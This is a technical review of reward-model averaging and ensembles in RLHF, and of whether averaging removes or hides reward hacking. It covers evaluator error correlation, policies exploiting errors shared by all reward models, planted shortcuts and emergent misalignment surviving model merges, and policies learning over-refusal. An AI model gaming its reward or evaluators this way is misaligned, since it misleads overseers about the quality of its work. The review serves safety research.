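Ramé and colleagues tested WARM (weight averaged reward models) on summaries of Reddit posts. They built all their reward models from PaLM-XXS, a small Google language model, in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned PaLM-XXS to write summaries and saved checkpoints after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps.
2. They added a final layer that turns the model's internal features into a score. They trained this layer on its own first, then gave every reward model the same copy.
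3. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data. The runs saw the data in different orders, used slightly different hyperparameters and started from different checkpoints.
4. They ranked the ten models by accuracy and averaged the weights of the best M.

The common pre-training and final layer keep the models close enough to average, while the variations in step 3 make their errors differ.

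The test used 92,000 pairs of summaries from a different family of language models than the one that produced the training data. Single reward models picked the better summary about 76% of the time, and averaging the weights of two added less than one percentage point. Averaging their scores instead gave almost the same accuracy, as the Taylor expansion predicts for models whose weights stay close. Averaging the weights of two checkpoints from the same training run helped less than averaging those of models from separate runs.

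### Features that only some models learn

The two kinds of averaging differed more when Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, so that the worse summary was marked as the better one. Across many pairs of reward models, the weight average agreed with the swapped labels about 6 percentage points less often than the ensemble did, which means it had memorized fewer mistakes. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, but about 2 points more accurate on the unfamiliar summaries.

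Weight averaging did not remove most of the memorization. In the main example, the averaged model still agreed with about 45% of the swapped labels. A model with the same accuracy on new pairs (about 77%) that had memorized nothing would have agreed with only about 23%.

To explain the difference, the researchers use a simplified reward model with two layers. Let fⱼ be 1 if the first layer detects feature j and 0 otherwise. The second layer gives the feature a weight ωⱼ, which is 1 if the model has learned the feature and 0 otherwise. The feature's effect on the score is proportional to ωⱼfⱼ. In each training run, the model learns the feature with probability p.

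An ensemble averages the product ωⱼfⱼ over the models. The product is 1 in a fraction p of the models and 0 in the rest, so its average approaches p. A weight average takes the mean of ωⱼ and the mean of fⱼ separately, then multiplies them. Each mean approaches p, so their product approaches p².

The result p² applies when the number of models is unlimited. With M models, the expected weight is p² + p(1 − p)/M. The table compares a feature that 90% of runs learn with one that 20% learn.

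| Method | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of any size | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 |
| Weight average of 2 models | 0.86 | 0.12 | 7.1 |
| Weight average of 6 models | 0.83 | 0.07 | 12.4 |
| Weight average of unlimited models | 0.81 | 0.04 | 20.3 |

If each run memorizes different wrong labels, the features used to memorize them are rare, and weight averaging suppresses them more than an ensemble does. With L layers instead of two, a feature's weight falls to p^L.

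The argument depends only on how often reward models learn a feature, not on whether the feature is a good guide to quality. If only 20% of the models learn to detect invented facts in a summary, that feature has a fifth as much influence in a large weight average as in an ensemble. A feature that every model learns keeps its full influence under both methods. Ramé and colleagues accept that if every reward model relies on length, WARM probably will too.

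The derivation also assumes non-overlapping features, almost no noise in the inputs, and unlimited training data. Its least realistic assumption is probably that a model learns each feature completely or not at all. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model share most of their features and differ mainly in how strongly they use them. The real effect should therefore be smaller than the one in the table, which fits the measured differences of a few points.

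### What WARM gained

Ramé and colleagues first used WARM for best-of-n sampling, with up to 1,000 summaries to select from. The selected summary beat a random one up to 92.5% of the time. An average of six reward models did better than an average of two, which did better than a two-model ensemble and the two best single models.

They then trained policies with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty of 0.003. To track overoptimization, they scored the policies with PaLM-XS, a larger reward model that was pre-trained separately. This control reward rose at first and later collapsed. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse, and going from two to six also raised the peak. Going from six to ten delayed it further but didn't raise the peak, which the researchers suspect is because the last four models were less accurate than the first six.

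The best policy trained with six averaged reward models beat the supervised starting model in 99.8% of comparisons. After 3,500 steps, it beat a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons.

Part of that lead may come from the choice of KL penalty. The researchers found that the best penalty was weaker for WARM than for a single reward model, because a policy can safely move further from its starting point when its reward is more reliable. Both policies in the main comparison used the same penalty, so the single-model policy might have done better with a stronger one.

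A more serious problem is that the same large language model, PaLM-L, labeled the preferences used to train the reward models and later judged which policy's summaries were better. If PaLM-L overrated summaries that sound confident, the reward models would learn to do the same, the policy would learn to sound confident, and PaLM-L would then rate its summaries too highly. The 79.4% win rate therefore shows that WARM captured PaLM-L's preferences better than a single reward model did, but it cannot reveal errors in those preferences. Ramé and colleagues cite evidence that PaLM-L agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, but this may not hold for summaries from a policy optimized to match PaLM-L's preferences.

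The control reward model is a partial check. Its score collapsed during training, so it could detect at least some reward hacking. In a best-of-n test, the control model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, and WARM again beat the single models and the ensemble. This design matches Gao and colleagues' experiments with a gold reward model, and it has the same limit because the control model's errors count as correct.

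The comparison with ensembles is also narrow. To save compute, the researchers tested only ensembles of two models. Weight averaging did better than ensembling at that size, but they didn't compare averages of six and ten models with ensembles of the same size.

### Means, minimums and penalties for disagreement

An ensemble can do more than average its scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine scores R₁, …, R_k for the same response:

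- **Mean:** (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ
- **Worst case:** minᵢ Rᵢ
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the cost of disagreement.

For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. All ten models give a second response a score of 1.

| Rule | Disputed response | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1 |
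| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.5 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Worst case | −1 | 1 |

The mean ranks the disputed response higher, while both cautious rules rank the agreed one higher. Under the worst-case rule, a warning from a single model can lower the score, whereas weight averaging nearly removes rare warnings in the simplified model above. The worst-case rule can also be too cautious, because one mistaken model can give a good response a low score.

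Coste and colleagues tested the rules with Gao and colleagues' method, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each ensemble had five proxies of 44 million parameters each, trained on the same data with different random seeds. In half of the tests, they swapped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules beat the average single reward model, raising the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean overoptimized with noisy labels, while the cautious rules showed no overoptimization in either case.

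Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With noisy labels, preventing overoptimization of a single reward model took a penalty of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final score.

The reward models disagreed more as PPO progressed. When the policy trained on their mean score, the variance of their scores grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones, as the policy moved towards responses that only some of the models overrated. With noisy labels and an uncertainty penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%.

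The benefits held for proxy reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and for different amounts of preference data, so ensembles add to the gains from larger or better-trained reward models. Ensembles of four or five models generally did better than ensembles of three.

Running five large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) proposes sharing the body of the network and training only several final layers, each giving its own score. With three such layers on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the fall in gold reward seen under standard PPO. But the scores all depend on the same internal features, so an error in those features probably affects every score.

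### One formula for the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three rules from a single formula. The paper replaces the single score for each response with a probability distribution p(r) over its possible rewards. An ensemble's scores are one way to estimate this distribution.

They then imagine an adversary who may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but who pays a cost for moving away from p. The reward that the policy should train on is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

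r_cautious = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + τ · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The adversary's best choice gives more probability to low rewards, with Q(r) ∝ p(r) · exp(−r/τ). Substituting this back gives

r_cautious = −τ log E_p[exp(−r/τ)].

When τ is very large, the adversary cannot move away from p, so the formula gives the mean. As τ approaches zero, the adversary can move freely and the formula gives the worst case. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2τ), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2τ).

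The disputed response from the earlier example shows when the normal approximation works. Its mean score is 1.40 and its lowest score is −1.

| τ | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |

The exact formula and the approximation agree at τ = 10. At τ = 0.2, the approximation falls below the lowest score from any of the ten models. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. Estimating the variance from a few models is also unreliable, with a relative error of about 71% for five models.

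Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same τ for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which would leave developers with one less setting to tune. This default looks far too cautious for typical experiments. Coste and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01, which would give λ = 50 under this default, whereas values of 0.1 and 0.5 worked in their tests. Hahami and colleagues note that the two settings need not be equal, but their derivation does not determine the ratio.

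The derivation also assumes caution without justifying it. The same paper shows that a standard Bayesian treatment leads to +τ log E_p[exp(r/τ)], which raises the reward of uncertain responses. The choice between lowering and raising that reward depends on whether developers expect the policy to exploit the uncertainty. In RLHF they have good reason to expect this, because disagreement between the reward models grew under the mean rule.

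All of these rules need a distribution of scores. Weight averaging takes less compute to run, but it produces only one score and so loses this information. Even with a full ensemble, the variance is informative only if it is high where the reward models are wrong. An error that all the models share produces no disagreement, so it reaches the policy under every rule.

### Merging experts inside one reward model

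In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) average parts of one reward model instead of several complete models. They copy each feed-forward layer of a language model into eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a small router chooses which of the others process each token. After training the enlarged model on preference data, they merge the experts in each layer into one by taking a weighted average. The always-active expert gets a fixed weight, and the others are weighted by how much the router uses them. The merged reward model is as small and fast as the original.

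The UMM-RM experiments used PPO to train policies for 3,000 steps, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. With an ordinary reward model built on TinyLlama-1.1B, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, it rose for most of the run and declined slightly near the end. UMM-RM resisted overoptimization better when it had been trained with four or six routed experts than with two.

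The merging step itself seems to help. With four or six routed experts, the merged reward model led to higher gold scores than the same experts before merging. Both versions came from the same training, so extra capacity or data cannot explain the difference.

The gains were smaller when GPT-4.1 nano compared the final responses. The table shows results for the policy trained with the six-expert version. The remaining comparisons were ties.

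| Opponent | UMM-RM wins | UMM-RM losses |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 23.3% |
| Policy trained on the mean of four models | 22.0% | 17.6% |
| Policy trained on the uncertainty-weighted score | 23.9% | 13.7% |
| Policy trained on the worst-case score | 28.3% | 11.5% |
| Supervised starting model | 32.3% | 27.8% |

UMM-RM clearly beat the ordinary reward model, but its policy was only slightly better than the starting model. The four-expert version won 11.8% of comparisons against the mean of four models and lost 17.1%.

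The reward models in this study were weak. On three other preference datasets, the ordinary TinyLlama reward model chose the preferred response 44.6% to 52.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. UMM-RM reached 57.6% to 60.8%. Fu and Xue also trained every policy without a KL penalty, although Coste and colleagues found that ensembles need at least a small one to prevent overoptimization in PPO. UMM-RM's advantage over ensembles might shrink with stronger reward models and a tuned penalty.

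### Later tests of WARM

Fu and Xue included WARM in their PPO experiments, averaging three reward models trained with different learning rates. They report that every version of UMM-RM beat the score ensembles, but they report higher gold scores than WARM only for the versions with four or six experts. This suggests that WARM did better than the ensembles in their test, although it used three models and the ensembles used four.

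*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. It introduced InfoRM, a reward model that compresses its internal representation to keep mainly the information that predicts preferences. To compare InfoRM with other reward models, the researchers used each one to train four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4 judged the results. The table shows InfoRM's lead over each of the others (its win percentage minus its loss percentage), averaged over four sets of prompts. A smaller lead means the other reward model did better.

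| InfoRM's lead over | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 50 | 61 | 62 | 44 |
| WARM | 44 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Mean of scores | 36 | 21 | 22 | 32 |
| Uncertainty-weighted score | 33 | 30 | 31 | 35 |
| Worst-case score | 27 | 37 | 31 | 29 |

WARM did better on average than one ordinary reward model, which supports the basic finding of Ramé and colleagues with a different judge and different models. But it did worse than the ordinary reward model in three of the 16 combinations of language model and prompt set, and all three ensembles did better than WARM in all 16. The best ensemble rule was the worst-case score on the two Llama models and the plain mean on Mistral and Qwen.

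These comparisons are indirect. WARM and the ensembles were never compared with each other, and a direct comparison could rank them differently. The gap also depended on the training prompts. In a variant with twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which made reward hacking less likely, WARM was slightly better than the best ensemble on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness.

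A KL penalty sometimes mattered more than the choice of reward model. On Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, InfoRM's average lead was close to zero over an ordinary reward model with a tuned KL penalty, but 44 points over WARM. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, its average lead was 54 points over the ordinary model with the KL penalty and 41 points over WARM. Miao and colleagues apparently trained the WARM policies without a KL penalty, whereas Ramé and colleagues always used one. The results from Miao and colleagues may therefore understate how well WARM works with a KL penalty.

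## Does averaging remove reward hacking or hide it?

Averaging removes some reward hacks and hides others. It works best against exploits that depend on an error in only one or a few of the averaged models. An exploit that works on every model survives, and the models' agreement can make it look like a good response. For averaged policies, the evidence is indirect. Researchers have merged models that had planted shortcuts and models that were trained on harmful advice, but it appears that no one has published a test of whether reward hacks learned by policies survive merging.

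### What would count as removal

Averaging has removed a reward hack if the true reward rises and the exploit does not return when developers optimize harder or change the prompts. It has hidden the hack if the exploit has only become rarer, or if the evaluators in use cannot detect it.

Suppose averaging cuts the rate of an exploit from 5% of responses to 0.1%. A test with 300 prompts has a 74% chance of finding no cases, but a service that gives a million responses a day would still produce about 1,000 with the exploit. The lower rate benefits users, but developers who think the exploit is gone may train longer or weaken the KL penalty, which can raise the rate again.

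An exploit can also stay as common as before but go undetected because the final judge makes the same errors as the reward models. PaLM-L may have done this in the WARM experiments. When this happens, the measured "true" reward can rise even if the answers get worse.

### The mathematics of shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the score that evaluator j gives a response into three parts:

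rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ.

Here q is the response's quality, bⱼ is an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and eⱼ is the evaluator's error on this response. Of the two errors, bⱼ and eⱼ, only eⱼ can change which response wins.

Suppose each of J evaluators has an error variance of σ², and the errors of two evaluators have an average correlation of ρ. The sum of the errors has variance Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

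Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

With independent evaluators, the variance would be σ²/J. The correlated evaluators are therefore worth

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten evaluators with ρ = 0.5 are worth about 1.8, and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is worth more than 1/ρ = 2.

If the evaluators have the same offsets, their disagreement, measured as the expected squared distance between their scores and the mean score, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. This and the variance of the mean error add up to σ², so for evaluators of a given accuracy, more agreement means a larger error in their average. The table shows three panels of ten evaluators, all with σ² = 1.

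| Correlation ρ | Disagreement | Variance of the mean error | Effective number of evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The panel that agrees most has the least reliable average. Developers who penalize disagreement or discard disputed responses get almost no warning from it.

### How search exploits the remaining error

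Afrin and Shihab next consider best-of-n sampling with K responses, using the mean score to choose. The mean score cannot overstate the chosen response by more than the offset plus the largest error among the K candidates. If the mean errors are no more extreme than normally distributed errors with variance v, then

expected overstatement ≤ b̄ + √(2v log K),

where b̄ is the average offset. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most 2√(2v log K). The offset drops out because it does not affect the ranking.

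With one evaluator (v = 1), no offset and 100 responses, the bound on the overstatement is 3.03. Ten evaluators with ρ = 0.5 lower it to 2.25, but it returns to 3.03 at about 4,300 responses. Even with unlimited evaluators at the same correlation, it returns to 3.03 at 10,000. In general, the bound for a panel equivalent to J_eff independent evaluators at K^J_eff responses equals the bound for a single evaluator at K responses. Adding correlated evaluators therefore only delays the bound's growth, which resembles the delayed collapse of the control reward under WARM.

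These are upper limits, and real losses can be much smaller. In simulations with normal errors, the average overstatement was at most 56% of its bound, and the average loss of quality at most 12%. For independent normal errors, the largest error grows roughly as √log K, but the loss of quality may not grow at the same rate.

The assumption about extreme errors matters more for reward hacking. If all the evaluators overrate one response in 1,000 by 5 points, this adds only 0.025 to the error variance, but a long enough search will almost certainly find such a response, as in the earlier best-of-n example. Low error variance therefore does not rule out a rare exploit. Afrin and Shihab also warn that correlations alone do not establish the condition their bound needs.

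### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared error

Developers might hope to detect shared errors by studying the scores more closely. Afrin and Shihab prove that this cannot work without further assumptions. Take any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero. Add h to every response's quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error:

(q + h) + bⱼ + (eⱼ − h) = q + bⱼ + eⱼ.

Suppose three evaluators score a response 7, 8 and 9. Its quality may be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or 5, with errors of 2, 3 and 4. The average is exactly right in the first case and 3 points too high in the second. Developers can't tell the two cases apart from the scores, because every statistic they can calculate from them, including the disagreement between evaluators, is the same in both.

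Developers therefore need outside evidence, such as human judgements or answers that a program can check, but this evidence can also mislead. If they compare all the evaluators with one noisy judge, the judge's noise enters every estimated error and looks like an error the evaluators share. Using two judges and keeping only what both comparisons have in common removes this noise, provided that the judges' errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors. If a judge makes the same mistakes as the evaluators, the comparison hides the shared error.

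### Audits of real evaluators

Afrin and Shihab tested panels of up to four reward models, drawn from three model families. Each panel selected from 32 responses generated by one of two small language models, and a reward model from a fourth family stood in for true quality. The four-model panels were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent evaluators. Compared with a single reward model, they reduced overstatement by 33% for one response generator and 46% for the other, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%. Every comparison used the same single reward model, so these differences may partly reflect its particular weaknesses.

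A second audit avoided that problem by testing every combination of five reward models on school math problems, where exact answers provided the true reward. On average, averaging five models instead of using one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and cut overstatement by 0.107 on the audit's score scale. The five-model average chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although a correct answer was available for about 37%. Weighting the models by their error correlations, penalizing uncertainty or taking the minimum score did not clearly choose better answers than the plain average.

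The ensemble therefore made the scores more accurate without making the chosen answers much better. A developer who tracked only the gap between proxy and true reward would have overestimated the progress. The generator solved 3% of problems per attempt, so the effect may be a different size in stronger models.

The same audit tried to certify a limit on the remaining error. With 80 pairs of responses, the calculated limit was as wide as the score scale, so it was valid but useless. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

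Language models that judge responses directly have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten judges by prompting five open models in two ways each. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 2.18 effective votes from nine judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the test items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

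Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. Their mean accuracy was 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies did not help. Frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

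Adding five weaker open models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% against 93.3%). Accurate judges with shared errors can be the better choice on a fixed test, but those few errors matter more under optimization, because the policy can learn to produce the cases where the judges err together.

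Training judges with different random seeds added very little. Two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and the second added just 0.11 effective judges. The average correlation can also miss a problem concentrated in a subgroup of judges. When Hossain and colleagues introduced errors into a subgroup, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable.

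### Exploits that survived in reward model ensembles

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, show what shared errors look like in trained policies. At each of three sizes, they pre-trained five T5 language models that differed only in random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model for each task. With the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they could compare ensembles whose members had different pre-training with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

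The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They diverged on responses the policy had optimized. When two models with different pre-training each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

Ensembles were more useful when their models differed in pre-training. In best-of-n sampling for summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with one large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose models differed in fine-tuning, and 90% with an ensemble whose models differed in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles whose models differed in pre-training.

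The result counts against weight averaging, which usually needs models with the same pre-training and so is mostly limited to the less diverse kind of ensemble. WARM does add some variety by starting from different checkpoints.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five exploits that even the ensembles with different pre-training did not prevent.

| Task | Change during training with the ensemble |
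|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | About half the answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data |
| Reddit summaries | Summaries became twice as long |
| Reddit summaries | The text they shared with the original post doubled |
| News summaries trained for factual consistency | Summaries became much shorter |
| News summaries trained for factual consistency | Fewer summaries included numbers |

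The preference data explain some of these habits. People slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and the policies wrote summaries that were far longer and copied far more than any in the data. The lists are harder to explain this way, because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Short summaries without numbers contain less for a factuality checker to flag, so every reward model scored them higher.

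Ensemble members tend to disagree about close calls within familiar data. Far from that data, they may all extend the same pattern in the same direction, so they agree on responses that none of them can score accurately. In the earlier three-response example, the combined optimum similarly favoured an answer that both reward models overrated, because neither gave it a low score.

Hacking was also more visible when the evaluator was PaLM-2, which had not seen the preference data used to train the reward models, than when it was a larger T5 model trained on that data. Coste and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about ensembles, but they used labels from a gold model instead of human preferences.

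Later work found similar limits with other evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average judgement of four language models from different developers. The reward became smoother, but the policy still found strategies that exploited all four. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected new preferences over several rounds. Averaging the successive reward models' scores or weights gave no clear gain over using only the latest model. Training one reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked better, probably because new labels can correct an error that every earlier model shares.

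*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) distinguishes hacks tied to a single answer, which stay within the training set, from hacks tied to a form of response, which carry over to new questions. A policy gains nothing elsewhere by learning that a judge wrongly accepts one date for one historical event, but if the judge accepts any answer with a certain style of explanation, the policy can use that style everywhere. Shared errors can also make a policy too cautious. When the judges are uncertain about the same things, the policy learns to refuse, and combining the judges does not correct this.

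### Which behaviours survive when policies merge?

Averaging policies raises a different problem, because the exploit is in the weights being averaged. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested this by training six BERT classifiers to recognize whether film reviews were positive. Each classifier also learned a different planted shortcut, such as reading the label from the order of two special tokens.

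Averaging all six models reduced accuracy on the shortcuts to about chance and slightly raised accuracy on ordinary reviews. A single model trained on the combined data kept all but a few of the shortcuts. In this case, averaging removed unwanted behaviour that direct optimization mostly kept. But when two models shared a shortcut, their average kept it with only a small loss of accuracy.

The researchers then fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, each on its own set of 3,000 news articles, with 1,000 articles shared by all three sets. They measured memorization with a score that is 1 for the original model and falls as a model memorizes more.

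| Model | Score on articles seen by one copy | Score on articles seen by all copies |
|---|---|---|
| Individual copy | 0.22 (its own articles) | 0.22 |
| Average of the three | about 0.66 | 0.24 |
| One model trained on all the articles | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Compared with direct training, averaging memorized less of what only one copy had seen and more of what all copies had seen.

Results for social biases were mixed. One classifier had learned a bias related to authors' age, and another a bias related to gender. Averaging reduced the age bias from 0.185 to 0.063, while training on the combined data reduced it only to 0.099. For gender bias, which started at 0.122, direct training did slightly better, reducing it to 0.033, compared with 0.047 for averaging. Zaman and colleagues explain that combining the data helps when it weakens the misleading correlation. It did not weaken the correlation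 in the shortcut experiment, because each special token predicted the label as reliably as before.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, found the same pattern in larger language models. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. They merged a model trained on bad medical advice with either a model trained on risky financial advice or a harmless one. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained.

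| Base model and merge partner | Partner's share 20% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, financial advice | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless | 62% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, financial advice | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | 45% | 5% | 1% |

The two harmful models were trained on different data, yet their average kept nearly all of the misalignment they shared. Averaging a harmful model equally with a harmless one almost eliminated the misalignment.

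Before that point, the merged model could appear safer than it was. With a 40% share of the harmless Qwen model, the medical model kept only 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give harmful medical answers. A developer who tested it only with general questions might find nothing wrong. Broad misalignment also faded faster than the harmful medical answers when the researchers kept a random part of the model's weight changes without merging. This suggests that the narrow behaviour is stored more redundantly in the weights.

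The strength of this effect depended on the partner model and the merging method. One strongly aligned partner removed both kinds of behaviour with a 10% share of the merge, when the researchers did not rescale its weight changes to match the harmful model's. When they did rescale and the share was 10%, a plain average of Qwen models kept 85% of both behaviours, while TIES kept 48% of the broad misalignment and 66% of the narrow harm.

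Behavioural tests can also miss a change inside a model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI identified an internal feature linked to toxic characters. This feature was more active in a model trained on data of which only 5% was harmful, and in a model trained to hack rewards, yet both models scored 0% on the researchers' misalignment test. The researchers did not merge any models.

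These experiments suggest that whether averaging removes reward hacking depends on how the policies were trained. Policies trained on the same reward model, as in WARP, can all learn the same exploit, which averaging should preserve. Specialists trained on different rewards are more likely to have different exploits, which averaging should weaken along with some of their useful skills. These are predictions, because the merged models learned their planted shortcuts and harmful advice through supervised training, not by hacking a reward.

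### Tests that would tell removal from hiding

The first requirement is a verifier that does not share the reward model's errors. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures the share of responses that the judge accepts but that are wrong according to a reference answer. It counts an exploit as established when its rate is at least 5 percentage points above its starting level at two consecutive checks. Measuring the rise prevents the judge's ordinary mistakes from counting as learned hacks.

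Where no exact answers exist, a panel of stronger judges can help detect reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined criteria that a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, newly marked as satisfied by a policy. During training, the share that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. A stronger verifier reduced this hacking but did not eliminate it. The true rates were probably higher, because the panel counted an error only when all its members agreed. The panel would also have missed any errors that all its members shared with the verifier.

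A second test measures the exploit at several points between the averaged policies. When Zaman and colleagues did this for their shortcuts, the shortcuts faded near the midpoint unless both models had learned them. For language models, the rate in sampled responses can wrongly suggest that averaging removed the exploit. Suppose one policy uses an exploit 60% of the time and the other 0.1%, the same rate as the starting model. Averaging the weights of policies that stay close should approximately average the log-odds of the exploit, in which case the merged policy would use it 3.7% of the time.

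The exploit is still 37 times as common as in the starting model, despite what looks like a large improvement. If the reward model always ranks the exploit first, best-of-16 sampling would select it 46% of the time. Researchers should therefore measure the probability of known exploits directly, compare it with the starting model's, and test the merged policy under best-of-n sampling.

The most demanding test is to train the merged policy and the original starting model against the same reward model, with the same settings, and record how soon each learns the exploit. If the merged policy learns it sooner, averaging left part of the behaviour in the weights. If both learn it equally fast, averaging probably removed the exploit from the policy, but the reward model would still have the flaw that rewarded it.

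The closest experiment comes from Wolf and colleagues. They trained a small policy for four rounds, starting the first from the supervised model. In each later round, they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses and retrained the reward model. They then moved the policy's weights part of the way back towards those from which the previous round had started, and resumed training from there. Average performance improved steadily, but policies that had strongly overoptimized in an early round did not recover. Restarting from the supervised model each time was more reliable. Moving part of the way back worked better with a larger reward model. These results suggest that moving part of the way back can fail to undo earlier overoptimization. But the reward model changed every round, and the researchers did not track individual exploits, so the experiment cannot show whether old hacks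 returned.

Averaged reward models need a different version of the test, in which researchers train a new policy well past the point where a single reward model fails. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives an example from coding tasks. Easier training problems had reduced reward hacking, but they might only have delayed it. When the researchers doubled the training from 400 to 800 steps, the hacking rate barely changed, which is evidence against a delay. WARM failed this kind of test, because its control reward eventually collapsed even with ten averaged models. If a run did stay stable, researchers would still need to check it with an independent verifier, because a policy can also settle on a flat but incorrect maximum.
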